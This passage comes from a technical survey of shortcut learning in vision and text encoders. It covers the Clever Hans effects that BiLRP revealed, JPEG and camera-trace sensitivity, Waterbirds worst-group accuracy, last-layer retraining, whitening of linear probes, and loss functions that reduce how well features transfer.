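Feature modification helped CLIP more than latent target decoding did, but it did not help VSE++. This may be because feature modification weakens the features an encoder is using, which helps only if the encoder has others it can use instead. CLIP had such features from its original training, whereas VSE++ still had to learn them, which latent target decoding separately encouraged. Neither method brought either model back to the score it reached without the numbers.

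### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

Bleeker and colleagues looked for a shortcut they had added themselves. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the paper as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

The main tool, BiLRP, shows which parts of two images make an encoder represent them as similar. It builds on *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which explains a single number in a network's output. LRP divides that number among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

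The similarity of two images *x* and *x′* is the dot product of their representations. If *Φₖ(x)* is the *k*th number in the representation of *x*, the dot product is the sum of *Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′)* over all *k*. BiLRP breaks this sum down as follows:

1. For each *k*, use LRP to divide *Φₖ(x)* among the parts of the first image and *Φₖ(x′)* among the parts of the second.
2. Multiply the share of every part of the first image by the share of every part of the second.
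3. Add up these products over all *k*. The result is one contribution for each pair of parts.

In the researchers' notation, this is *BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))*, where ⊗ stands for the multiplication in the second step.

Suppose one number in the representation is 2 for the first of two X-rays and 1 for the second, so it adds 2 × 1 = 2 to their similarity. LRP assigns 1.5 of the first value to a printed label and 0.5 to the lungs. For the second value, it assigns 0.8 to the label and 0.2 to the lungs. The two labels then contribute 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the similarity. The label in the first image and the lungs in the second contribute 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, the lungs in the first and the label in the second contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the two pairs of lungs contribute 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The pair of labels therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 2, or 60%.

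BiLRP doesn't require class labels or a suspected shortcut, which makes it useful for encoders that will serve many tasks. But a person still has to look at the highlighted parts and decide whether they are relevant.

### X-rays, trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. They trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All 342 images with COVID came from a collection on GitHub, which also supplied 193 images without it. Another 2,597 images without COVID came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had collected them before the pandemic.

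On the test set, the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on images with and without COVID, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but diagnosed COVID in 40% of the GitHub images without COVID. The test set had only 25 such GitHub images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be too high for a diagnostic tool.

The mix of sources inflated the overall score. The test set had 70 images with COVID and 70 without, and 45 of those without came from the NIH. A classifier that diagnosed COVID in every GitHub image and no NIH image would therefore reach a balanced accuracy of 82% without examining the lungs. The actual classifier had learned more than this rule, since it scored 75.2% on the GitHub images alone, where the rule would score 50%.

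BiLRP traced the similarity between X-rays with COVID largely to printed annotations. LRP showed that the classifier also used annotations in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID. The GitHub images without COVID had different annotations from the NIH images, which helps explain why the classifier so often misclassified the GitHub ones.

The researchers then compared CLIP and SimCLR with Barlow Twins, which matches altered copies of a photograph without using negatives, and with a network trained on ImageNet labels. All four used the ResNet-50 architecture. They trained two linear classifiers on each encoder, one for eight kinds of truck and one for sixteen kinds of fish.

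| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Some ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks have a line of text in the lower left corner, and BiLRP showed that CLIP used this text to match them. When the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test images, CLIP fell from the most accurate of the three best encoders to barely above Barlow Twins. More than half of its errors were images misclassified as "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

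Switching off the five channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy on the images with logos to 85.0% without lowering its accuracy on the originals. Switching off twenty lowered both scores to 81.2%, so those channels evidently did more than detect text.

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched photographs of fish by the faces of people in them, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by people's bodies. Only the network trained on labels clearly matched them by the fish. In ImageNet, people appear mostly with six of the sixteen kinds of fish, including tench and coho salmon. To break this link, the researchers kept only the photographs with people and reweighted the classes so that none counted for more than ten images. SimCLR's score fell by 3.6 points and Barlow Twins' by 7.5.

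The people in the photographs don't account for all of these drops. SimCLR did just as badly on photographs without people, and CLIP did worse on them. Every photograph is in one of these two groups, so both groups could score below the full test set only because of the reweighting. The types of errors are better evidence of the people's effect. On the photographs with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were one of the six kinds that usually appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

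### Noise from resizing

A person could spot the logo or the angler in these photographs, but Kauffmann and colleagues also found that some models depended on fine noise that is much harder to see. PatchCore detects defects in manufactured goods by using a pretrained encoder to extract features from small patches of a photograph and comparing them with those of flawless products. The researchers first shrank the photographs with a crude method that left noise in them, then switched to a smoother one, as a factory might after a software update.

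The photographs now looked cleaner, but PatchCore's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The score of a simpler detector that compared pixels directly fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and it missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring all the training and test photographs raised the scores on the smoother photographs to 0.96 and 0.93, respectively.

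### JPEG settings as a clue to the class

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) argues that encoders pick up such traces because the traces help predict labels and captions. For example, when a camera or website saves a photograph as a JPEG, its settings determine how much fine detail is lost, and colour may also be stored at a lower resolution than brightness. These settings leave faint patterns in the pixels. If photographs of different subjects tend to have different settings, an encoder can use the patterns as a clue to the subject.

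To check for such clues, the researchers calculated Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when they correspond perfectly. For JPEG settings and classes, it was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are very low, and with so many classes the standard formula would give about 0.03 and 0.04 by chance alone. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the traces, but the two collections also differ in size and classes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

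Stojnić and colleagues found stronger evidence in a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings, from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. Even when *p* was 100%, the setting narrowed the choice only to about 45 classes, so the network still needed other features.

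As *p* rose, ResNet-50 became more accurate on test images whose settings were assigned to classes as in training. On the original test images, weak correlations made no noticeable difference, but strong ones lowered its accuracy. Testing only on images with the training correlation would have missed this drop.

### Recording a trace and being misled by it

The researchers measured separately whether an encoder recorded a trace and whether the trace misled it. To measure recording, they trained a linear probe to predict the setting. To measure how far a setting misled the encoder, they used a k-NN classifier and reprocessed the stored images for each test image in two ways:

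- The stored images of the correct class get the same setting as the test image, and all the others get a different one.
- The stored images of the wrong classes get the same setting as the test image, and those of the correct class get a different one.

If the encoder's features don't depend on the setting, the classifier is equally accurate in both cases. The difference in accuracy shows how much the setting contributes to the classifier's errors.

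Both measures rose with *p*. The probes also became better at predicting the make of the camera, the aperture of the lens and how much an image had been resized, although the researchers had not linked any of these to the classes. The network had apparently learned to pick up fine traces in general. The effect was similar when the researchers linked the classes to the amount of resizing instead of the JPEG setting, and when they used vision transformers instead of ResNet-50.

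Probes on different layers suggest how this happens. In every ResNet-50 tested, probes predicted the JPEG setting well from the early layers. In the network trained on the original photographs, the predictions gradually got worse in later layers. With a strong correlation, they were even better in later layers than in early ones.

When *p* was zero, making settings unrelated to classes, the network's features predicted JPEG settings only slightly better than chance, and less accurately than the features of a network trained on the original images. Stojnić and colleagues take this to confirm that the original images contain a correlation that networks exploit. But training on every class at every setting could also have taught the network to ignore settings, much as colour distortion teaches SimCLR to ignore colour. Comparisons between values of *p* avoid this problem because those training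 sets all contain the same mix of settings.

The same doubt applies to an experiment with generated images. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of the ImageNet classes, saved them all with the same JPEG settings, and trained a network on them. The network was about as sensitive to JPEG settings and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training data, but training on images whose settings never vary also doesn't teach a network to ignore those settings.

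### Camera settings and captions

Stojnić and colleagues studied captions in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web. About 40 million of the images include information about the camera. The researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings varied with the topic. Photographs of football, for instance, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

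They then selected three subsets of 6.4 million images each, which differed in how strongly the topic was associated with the camera's make, aperture, exposure and ISO speed (its sensitivity to light).

| Subset | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each combination of camera settings, only its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | For each combination, equal numbers from every topic | 0.166 |

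They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with CLIP's loss. To test how much the type of camera misled each encoder, they gave it a query photograph and had it search for another of the same subject taken with a different type of camera, such as a phone instead of a digital camera. They compared its success when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query with its success when they came from a different type. The encoder trained on the stronger subset was misled more than the baseline encoder. The one trained on the weaker subset tended to be misled less and was also the best of the three at classifying ImageNet photographs.

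Probes' accuracy at predicting the camera settings showed no such clear pattern. One encoder can therefore record a trace about as well as another and still be misled by it more. The selection may also have changed which subjects the subsets contain, so the differences in ImageNet accuracy are harder to interpret than those in the JPEG experiment. However, common topics in the baseline were generally common in the other two subsets as well.

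### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two ways of making encoders less sensitive. The first adds random colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale during training. The second adds a linear layer to the output of an already trained encoder. A classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the new output, and the layer then learns to make that prediction as uninformative as possible. The layer is also trained to keep each representation close to the original and to push apart the representations of images with the same setting. The classifier and the layer are trained alternately for ten rounds.

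The table gives the results for ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet images, with the differences in accuracy in percentage points.

| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted | Resizing predicted | Misled by JPEG | Misled by resizing | Misled by camera | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Random alterations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
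| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

With both remedies, probes could still predict the JPEG setting and the amount of resizing better than chance (16.7% and 33.3%), although the JPEG setting hardly misled the encoder any more. The linear layer also reduced the influence of resizing and of the camera, even though it was trained only on JPEG settings. The remedies lowered this network's accuracy by up to 1.7 points. Adding the linear layer to large released encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly.

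The random alterations also improved accuracy on shifted tests, from 26.4% to 30.0% on a collection of sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artworks and other renditions. However, sketches mostly lack colour, so training on greyscale images may have helped with them directly. The linear layer, which doesn't have this advantage, improved many of the released encoders on shifted tests, especially the most sensitive ones, but sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

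### Is the training method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts in their encoders came more from the training method than from the data. They point out that SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching crops of a photograph, which often contain the person in the middle, while CLIP learns from captions, for which text and faces are useful. Stojnić and colleagues attribute the traces in their encoders mainly to correlations in the training data.

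The comparison of encoders supports the first view less strongly than it appears to. CLIP and SimCLR differ in their training images as well as their training method. The network trained on labels had already been trained to classify the same kinds of truck and fish, which directly encouraged it to use features of the fish. The classifiers could exploit the people only because ImageNet's photographs show people with some kinds of fish much more often than with others.

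The controlled experiments show that both the data and the training method affect how sensitive the network is to JPEG settings. The network became more sensitive when the settings were more strongly linked to the classes and the method stayed the same. Adding random alterations during training on the same set of photographs made it less sensitive.

The training method also determines which correlations in the data are useful. Two crops of a photograph come from the same camera, so traces of the camera can help match them even if cameras are unrelated to subjects. Those traces help match a photograph to its caption only if they are related to what the caption describes. Breaking the link between cameras and subjects should therefore help a model trained on captions more than one trained on crops. Stojnić and colleagues report that DINO and DINOv2, which train on altered copies of photographs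 without captions, are less sensitive to camera traces than the other encoders but still affected by them. DINOv2's training already includes the colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion that reduced this sensitivity in other models, so its result doesn't show that training without labels or captions is enough to reduce it.

### When the traces are useful

Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the encoder, because otherwise everyone who builds on it has to find and fix the same shortcut. But a repair that suits most tasks can harm others, such as identifying firms from their logos, which needs the text channels that the researchers removed from CLIP.

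Stojnić and colleagues also found a use for camera and JPEG traces in detecting generated images. Earlier research had shown that CLIP's representations are good for telling these images from photographs, and the team suspected that this was partly because CLIP is sensitive to fine traces. They tested the idea with a nearest-neighbour classifier on their own ResNet-50 networks. The network trained on the original ImageNet images averaged 57.3% over 19 sets of generated images. The networks trained with strong links between JPEG settings and classes did noticeably better, though they were worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

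This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of CLIP's own ability to detect generated images comes from such traces. If much of it does, the linear layer that makes CLIP less sensitive to JPEG settings could also make it worse at detection. A newspaper checking whether pictures are genuine might then prefer the original encoder, while a wildlife survey that uses several makes of camera would be better off with the linear layer added.

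## Whether the intended feature is missing or only ignored

Stojnić and colleagues made trained encoders less sensitive to camera traces by adding a single linear layer, without retraining the encoders. So a network's reliance on a shortcut can depend on how its last layers weight its features, as well as on which features it has. A network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach may have no feature for the animal's shape, in which case it needs a new encoder. Or it may have that feature, like the earlier encoder that kept both, and may only need a new readout that gives shape more weight.

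### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for telling these cases apart. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes from a different collection, and the task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. These matched pictures form two groups, of 3,498 and 1,057, while the two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56.

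*Worst-group accuracy*, the counterpart of the worst-group error described earlier, is the accuracy on whichever of these four groups the network classifies worst.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds, starting each from ImageNet weights. They tested each network on birds in their scenes and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

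| Training pictures | Tested on birds in scenes | Tested on birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the birds misclassified most of the images in its worst group. On grey backgrounds, it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on grey backgrounds. It had evidently learned what the birds look like, but the background had more influence on its output in the images it misclassified.

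A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut, because unfamiliar clutter can also lower the score. The network in the last row was trained on grey and could not have learned the shortcut, yet it scored only 75.2% on birds in scenes.

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at the readout's scores before they are turned into probabilities. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network apparently processes the two almost separately and adds them up at the end, so different weights in the last layer could change the balance. When the task was instead to name the background, the bird became the shortcut, and a network trained on perfectly matched pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1%. With the birds removed, it reached 92.7%.

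### Deep feature reweighting

To test whether a new readout is enough to repair a network, Kirichenko and colleagues developed *deep feature reweighting*. It works as follows:

1. Train the encoder and readout on the whole training set in the ordinary way, and measure worst-group accuracy.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the readout, and compute the representations of some pictures that the network did not train on.
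3. Keep every picture from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. In this balanced set, the background carries no information about the bird.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced set, with a penalty that drives many of its weights to exactly zero. Do this for ten random draws and average the weights.
5. Measure worst-group accuracy again with the new readout.

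The penalty in the fourth step matters because the readout is trained on about 500 pictures, each represented by 2,048 numbers. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

The researchers tried the method on two image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and the shortcut is words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. They encoded the text with BERT, a language model.

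| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, old readout | Worst group, new readout | Average, old readout | Average, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

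Group DRO, a leading method, trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for the entire training set. It scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. The new readout did about as well on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it scored three points lower. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, as expected when a readout stops using a cue that is usually right.

The researchers then removed the small groups from the encoder's training data, so the Waterbirds training set had no birds in the wrong setting. Worst-group accuracy fell to 31.9% with the original readout, but refitting the readout on balanced data raised it to 89.9%. In another test, a stronger penalty on large weights during training lowered worst-group accuracy to 24.1% with the original readout, and a new readout raised it to 88.0%. A network's worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which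 features its encoder has learned.

### Features that training partly loses

The image encoders in the table had an advantage because they were pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from random weights to sort coloured digits into five classes, each of which usually had its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy for different strengths of the link between class and colour.

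| Colour agrees with the class in training | Old readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | Not tested |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At a 95% correlation, nearly all of the lost accuracy was due to the readout. At 100%, a new readout still recovered most of the loss, but accuracy stayed 17 points below that of the network trained without a correlation. The intended feature can therefore be partly missing and partly ignored in the same network. In the extreme case, the network doesn't learn the feature at all, as when SimCLR learned nothing useful about a small digit beside a large one.

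### The role of noise

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, derive when ordinary training will keep the intended feature. They study a linear network with two layers that predicts a number *y* instead of a class. In the simplest version, with one number for each feature, the data have the following structure:

- *y* equals the intended feature plus random noise with variance *c*.
- In training, the shortcut equals *y* plus random noise with variance *s*.
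- After the shift, the shortcut is nothing but noise, still with variance *s*.

Suppose the network gives the intended feature a weight of *α* and the shortcut a weight of 1 − *α*. The error in training is then *α* times the first noise minus (1 − *α*) times the second, and its average square is *α²c* + (1 − *α*)²*s*. This is smallest when *α = s/(c + s)*. The network therefore uses both features, since averaging two noisy sources gives a smaller error than using either alone, and it relies more on the less noisy one.

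The effect on the encoder is easiest to see when the representation is a single number that mixes the two features in these proportions. A new readout can't separate them because it can only multiply the mixture by a constant, which amplifies the shortcut's noise along with the intended feature. The table gives the results for an intended feature with a variance of 10.

| Noise in intended feature, *c* | Noise in shortcut, *s* | Weight on intended feature, *α* | Squared error after the shift, new readout | Lowest possible error |
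|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.15 | 4 |

For longer representations, Ye and colleagues prove that if the intended feature is less noisy than the shortcut, the error with a new readout ends up at most 1 + *c/s* times the lowest possible error. In the first row of the table, that limit is 1.25. They also prove that if the shortcut is less noisy, the error stays above the minimum and can be many times larger when the noise levels differ greatly.

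Waterbirds is a favourable case by this standard, because its labels are correct and 5% of its backgrounds are misleading. To make it less favourable, Ye and colleagues mislabelled some birds while keeping the mismatch between labels and backgrounds at 5%. They then fitted new readouts to two encoders, one trained on this data and one with its original ImageNet weights, and tested them on correct labels.

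With no wrong labels, training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points over the ImageNet encoder. With 10% wrong labels, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and it was already harmful at 6%, just above the shortcut's 5% error rate. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the change, but because it is based on a linear network, it gives little indication of how many wrong labels it should take for training to harm a ResNet-50.

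Their remedy, *Freeze then Train*, keeps some features unaffected by the labels. It runs the training pictures through a pretrained encoder, finds the directions in which the representations vary most, and freezes those as a quarter of the new representation. A second copy of the encoder supplies the remaining features and trains on the labels as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% wrong labels, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% after refitting the readout, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. With no wrong labels, ordinary training was slightly better, at 95.0% compared with 94.5%.

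Much of that gain came from keeping ImageNet features frozen. A representation made only of frozen features scored 93.1% at the highest noise level. Averaged over all six noise levels, it scored 92.9%, compared with 93.1% for the version with a quarter of its features frozen and 93.6% for one with half frozen. Combining frozen and unfrozen features helps, but choosing a good pretrained encoder seems to matter more.

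### Where shortcuts arise in a network

A new readout can only use what reaches the last layer, so it matters where in the network the intended feature is lost. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) measures this by swapping parts between two networks. One network trains on clean data, where the shortcut is uninformative, and the other trains on skewed data, where the shortcut usually predicts the label. All tests use clean data.

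Suppose the clean network has an error rate of 5% and the skewed one 30%. The two measures for the encoder are then:

- **Forgetting.** Keep the skewed network's encoder and train its readout on clean data. If the error is 12%, the encoder has cost 7 points compared with the clean network, because some of the intended feature is gone.
- **Encoding.** Keep the clean network's encoder and train its readout on skewed data. If the error is 20%, the skewed encoder accounts for the remaining 10 points up to 30%, because it makes the shortcut easier to use.

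Researchers can divide the network at any other layer in the same way. Tsoy and Konstantinov train the original and altered networks side by side, on the same images with and without the skew, so that the later layers adapt gradually to the earlier ones as they would in ordinary training. Fitting the later layers afterwards could lead them to learn different features and distort the comparison.

They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each and tested them on Waterbirds, CelebA, and small photographs watermarked with a digit in the corner. Shallow layers mostly added the shortcut, and deep layers mostly lost the intended feature. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the blocks' separate contributions generally did not add up to 100%, so the layers must interact.

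Where encoding and forgetting took place also varied between networks. In fine-tuned networks, the dataset and the architecture explained 87% of the variation for encoding, and the optimiser and the frequency of the skew explained 62% for forgetting. Freezing a given layer may therefore work for one network and fail for another. The results also suggest a limit to deep feature reweighting, since a new last layer cannot restore what the deep layers before it have lost.

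### Why a linear readout prefers large directions

The new readout has a bias of its own, although the discussion so far has treated it as neutral. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives this bias for the *maximum-margin classifier*. When a linear rule can separate the training pictures perfectly, as often happens if each representation has more numbers than there are pictures, many sets of weights separate them. Logistic regression with a vanishingly small penalty on large weights converges to the direction of one of these, the maximum-margin classifier.

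To find it, give each picture a label *y* of +1 or −1, and let its score be the weighted sum *w·x*, with the representations *x* centred on zero. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights for which *y(w·x)* is at least 1 for every picture. A change of units shows what that sum favours:

1. Find the uncorrelated directions along which the representations vary, which are the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. The variance along direction *k* is the eigenvalue *λₖ*. Write *xₖ* for a picture's value along that direction and *wₖ* for the classifier's weight.
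2. Divide each value by its standard deviation, so that *zₖ = xₖ/√λₖ*. In these *whitened* coordinates, every direction has a variance of 1.
3. Multiply each weight by the same standard deviation, so that *vₖ = wₖ√λₖ*. Then *vₖzₖ = wₖxₖ*, and every picture keeps its score.
4. Substitute *wₖ = vₖ/√λₖ* in the sum of squared weights. It becomes *Σ vₖ²/λₖ*.

The number *vₖ* measures how much direction *k* typically moves the score, so the last formula gives the penalty for relying on each direction. If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction has a variance of 1, a *v* of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.04 for the background and 1 for the bird. The classifier will therefore rely more on the background, even if the bird separates the classes just as well.

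A fixed penalty on large weights has the same effect, as in the earlier linear model, because it adds the same sum to the loss.

### Whitening the representation

*Whitening* removes this preference by training the classifier on the *z* values. The penalty is then *Σ vₖ²*, which weights all directions equally. Holstege and colleagues show that minimising this sum is the same as minimising the total of the squared scores, while still requiring a score of at least 1 in the right direction. The classifier no longer benefits from scoring easy pictures far beyond that threshold. For a linear probe on centred data, whitening with an ordinary penalty is also equivalent to Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs.

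Standardising, which is more common, divides each number in the representation by its own standard deviation but leaves the correlations between numbers unchanged. Suppose a hundred numbers all encode the background and are perfectly correlated. After standardising, each has a variance of 1, but the direction they share has a variance of 100.

Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on artificial data with 1,000 training examples. The intended feature was close to +1 or −1 and matched the label. The shortcut was five times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. The rest of the input was noise. An ordinary probe used the shortcut for the typical examples and memorised the exceptions using the noise, so it did worse as the number of noise features grew. After whitening, the probe was almost perfect when there were fewer noise features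 than examples, and it still did much better than the ordinary probe when there were more.

Their theorem gives the weights for very large samples with more noise features than examples. With this experiment's settings, the intended feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the shortcut about 0.02.

Whitening can fail badly when the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training sample, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns them into large but meaningless signals. To prevent this, the researchers use an estimator that adjusts each eigenvalue before the division. This adjustment made a clear difference on the artificial data but no significant one on the benchmarks.

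For the benchmarks, they fitted probes to encoders fine-tuned on each dataset and did not use any labels for the shortcut.

| Dataset | Effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 13.5 points higher than with the raw representation, and 23.6 points higher than after standardising |
| CelebA | Significantly higher than with either |
| MultiNLI | No significant difference |

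The whitened probe relied on directions of much smaller variance in all three datasets. Whitening therefore had the effect expected from the theory, but this did not help on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them to judge how two sentences relate. Whitening is based on the assumption that the shortcut lies along the directions of large variance. If the intended feature lies there, whitening removes an advantage that the designers would want to keep.

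Combining whitening with deep feature reweighting improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. This version of Waterbirds was demanding because the smallest group available for refitting had only 13 pictures, so each balanced set had only 52. Whitening lowered the worst-group accuracy of one other method, NeuronTune, by 0.8 points on MultiNLI. NeuronTune removes numbers from the representation that tend to be high when the network makes mistakes.

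### What retraining shows about the encoder

When a new readout succeeds, the frozen representation must contain enough information about the intended feature for a linear rule to use it. But this success doesn't show that the encoder learned the feature from the training under study. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contribution of ImageNet from that of each dataset.

| Encoder | Waterbirds, new readout | CelebA, new readout |
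|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet weights only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the dataset from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

An encoder pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds scored only four points below one that had trained on Waterbirds. The much-cited success on Waterbirds therefore comes largely from ImageNet, and is weak evidence that networks learn about birds despite a misleading background. CelebA is better evidence, because a network trained from random weights on data with the shortcut still learned features for hair colour.

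An encoder may also have features for something else that happen to suit the task. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a harder item, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new readout could then tell coats from dresses well, but a new readout on an encoder trained only on the 0s and 1s did about equally well, reaching 92.1%, so the first result doesn't show that the encoder had learned about clothes. When the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, the encoder trained on both halves did clearly better, at 99% to 92%. Without such a comparison, or a control task that shows how much a probe can learn by itself, researchers may wrongly conclude from a high score that training produced the features.

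A probe's failure to find the intended feature is harder to interpret. The low Waterbirds score for the network trained from random weights might mean that the shortcut kept it from learning bird features, or that 4,795 images are too few to learn them from scratch. A low score can also come from the readout. On Waterbirds, probes on the same frozen encoder differed by 23.6 points depending on whether the features were whitened or standardised, although neither step adds information.

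The same uncertainty remains when refitting the readout only partly succeeds. On images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed shape rather than texture in 21.4% of decisions. Refitting the readout on photographs with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those photographs raised it to 81.4%. The original encoder may have either weak shape features or features that a linear readout cannot combine properly.

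Retraining more of the network is not an easy way to tell whether the feature is missing or ignored, because a few hundred pictures are not enough to retrain it well. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% when they retrained the last layer from scratch on balanced data, 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers, and 35.6% when they retrained everything. A failed readout is good evidence that the feature is missing only if the same kind of readout, fitted to the same number of pictures, succeeds on an encoder known to have the feature.

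## Features that score better on their own objective and serve other uses worse

An encoder can also lose useful features by fitting its own task more closely, even when nothing in the data is misleading. For example, a network that learns to recognise sports cars by their shape, as its designers intended, may represent all sports cars in almost the same way. It will then do well at that task but badly at telling one model of sports car from another.

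### Nine losses and eight new tasks

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet labels with each of nine losses. The usual loss, softmax, is the negative log probability described earlier. Among the alternatives, label smoothing sets a target slightly below 100% for the correct class, and a logit penalty discourages large scores. Cosine softmax computes each class's score from the angle between the representation and that class's weights, ignoring their lengths.

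The researchers then froze each encoder and fitted linear readouts on eight other image datasets, including Stanford Cars (classifying car models) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (classifying cat and dog breeds). The table also gives the accuracy on Cars after fine-tuning the whole network, and a measure called class separation, explained below.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Pets, linear | Cars, linear | Cars, fine-tuned |
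|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 92.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 92.9% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 92.5% | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 92.6% | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 92.0% | 45.4% | 91.2% |
| Larger penalty on the last layer's weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 92.4% | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 92.3% | 48.3% | 91.2% |
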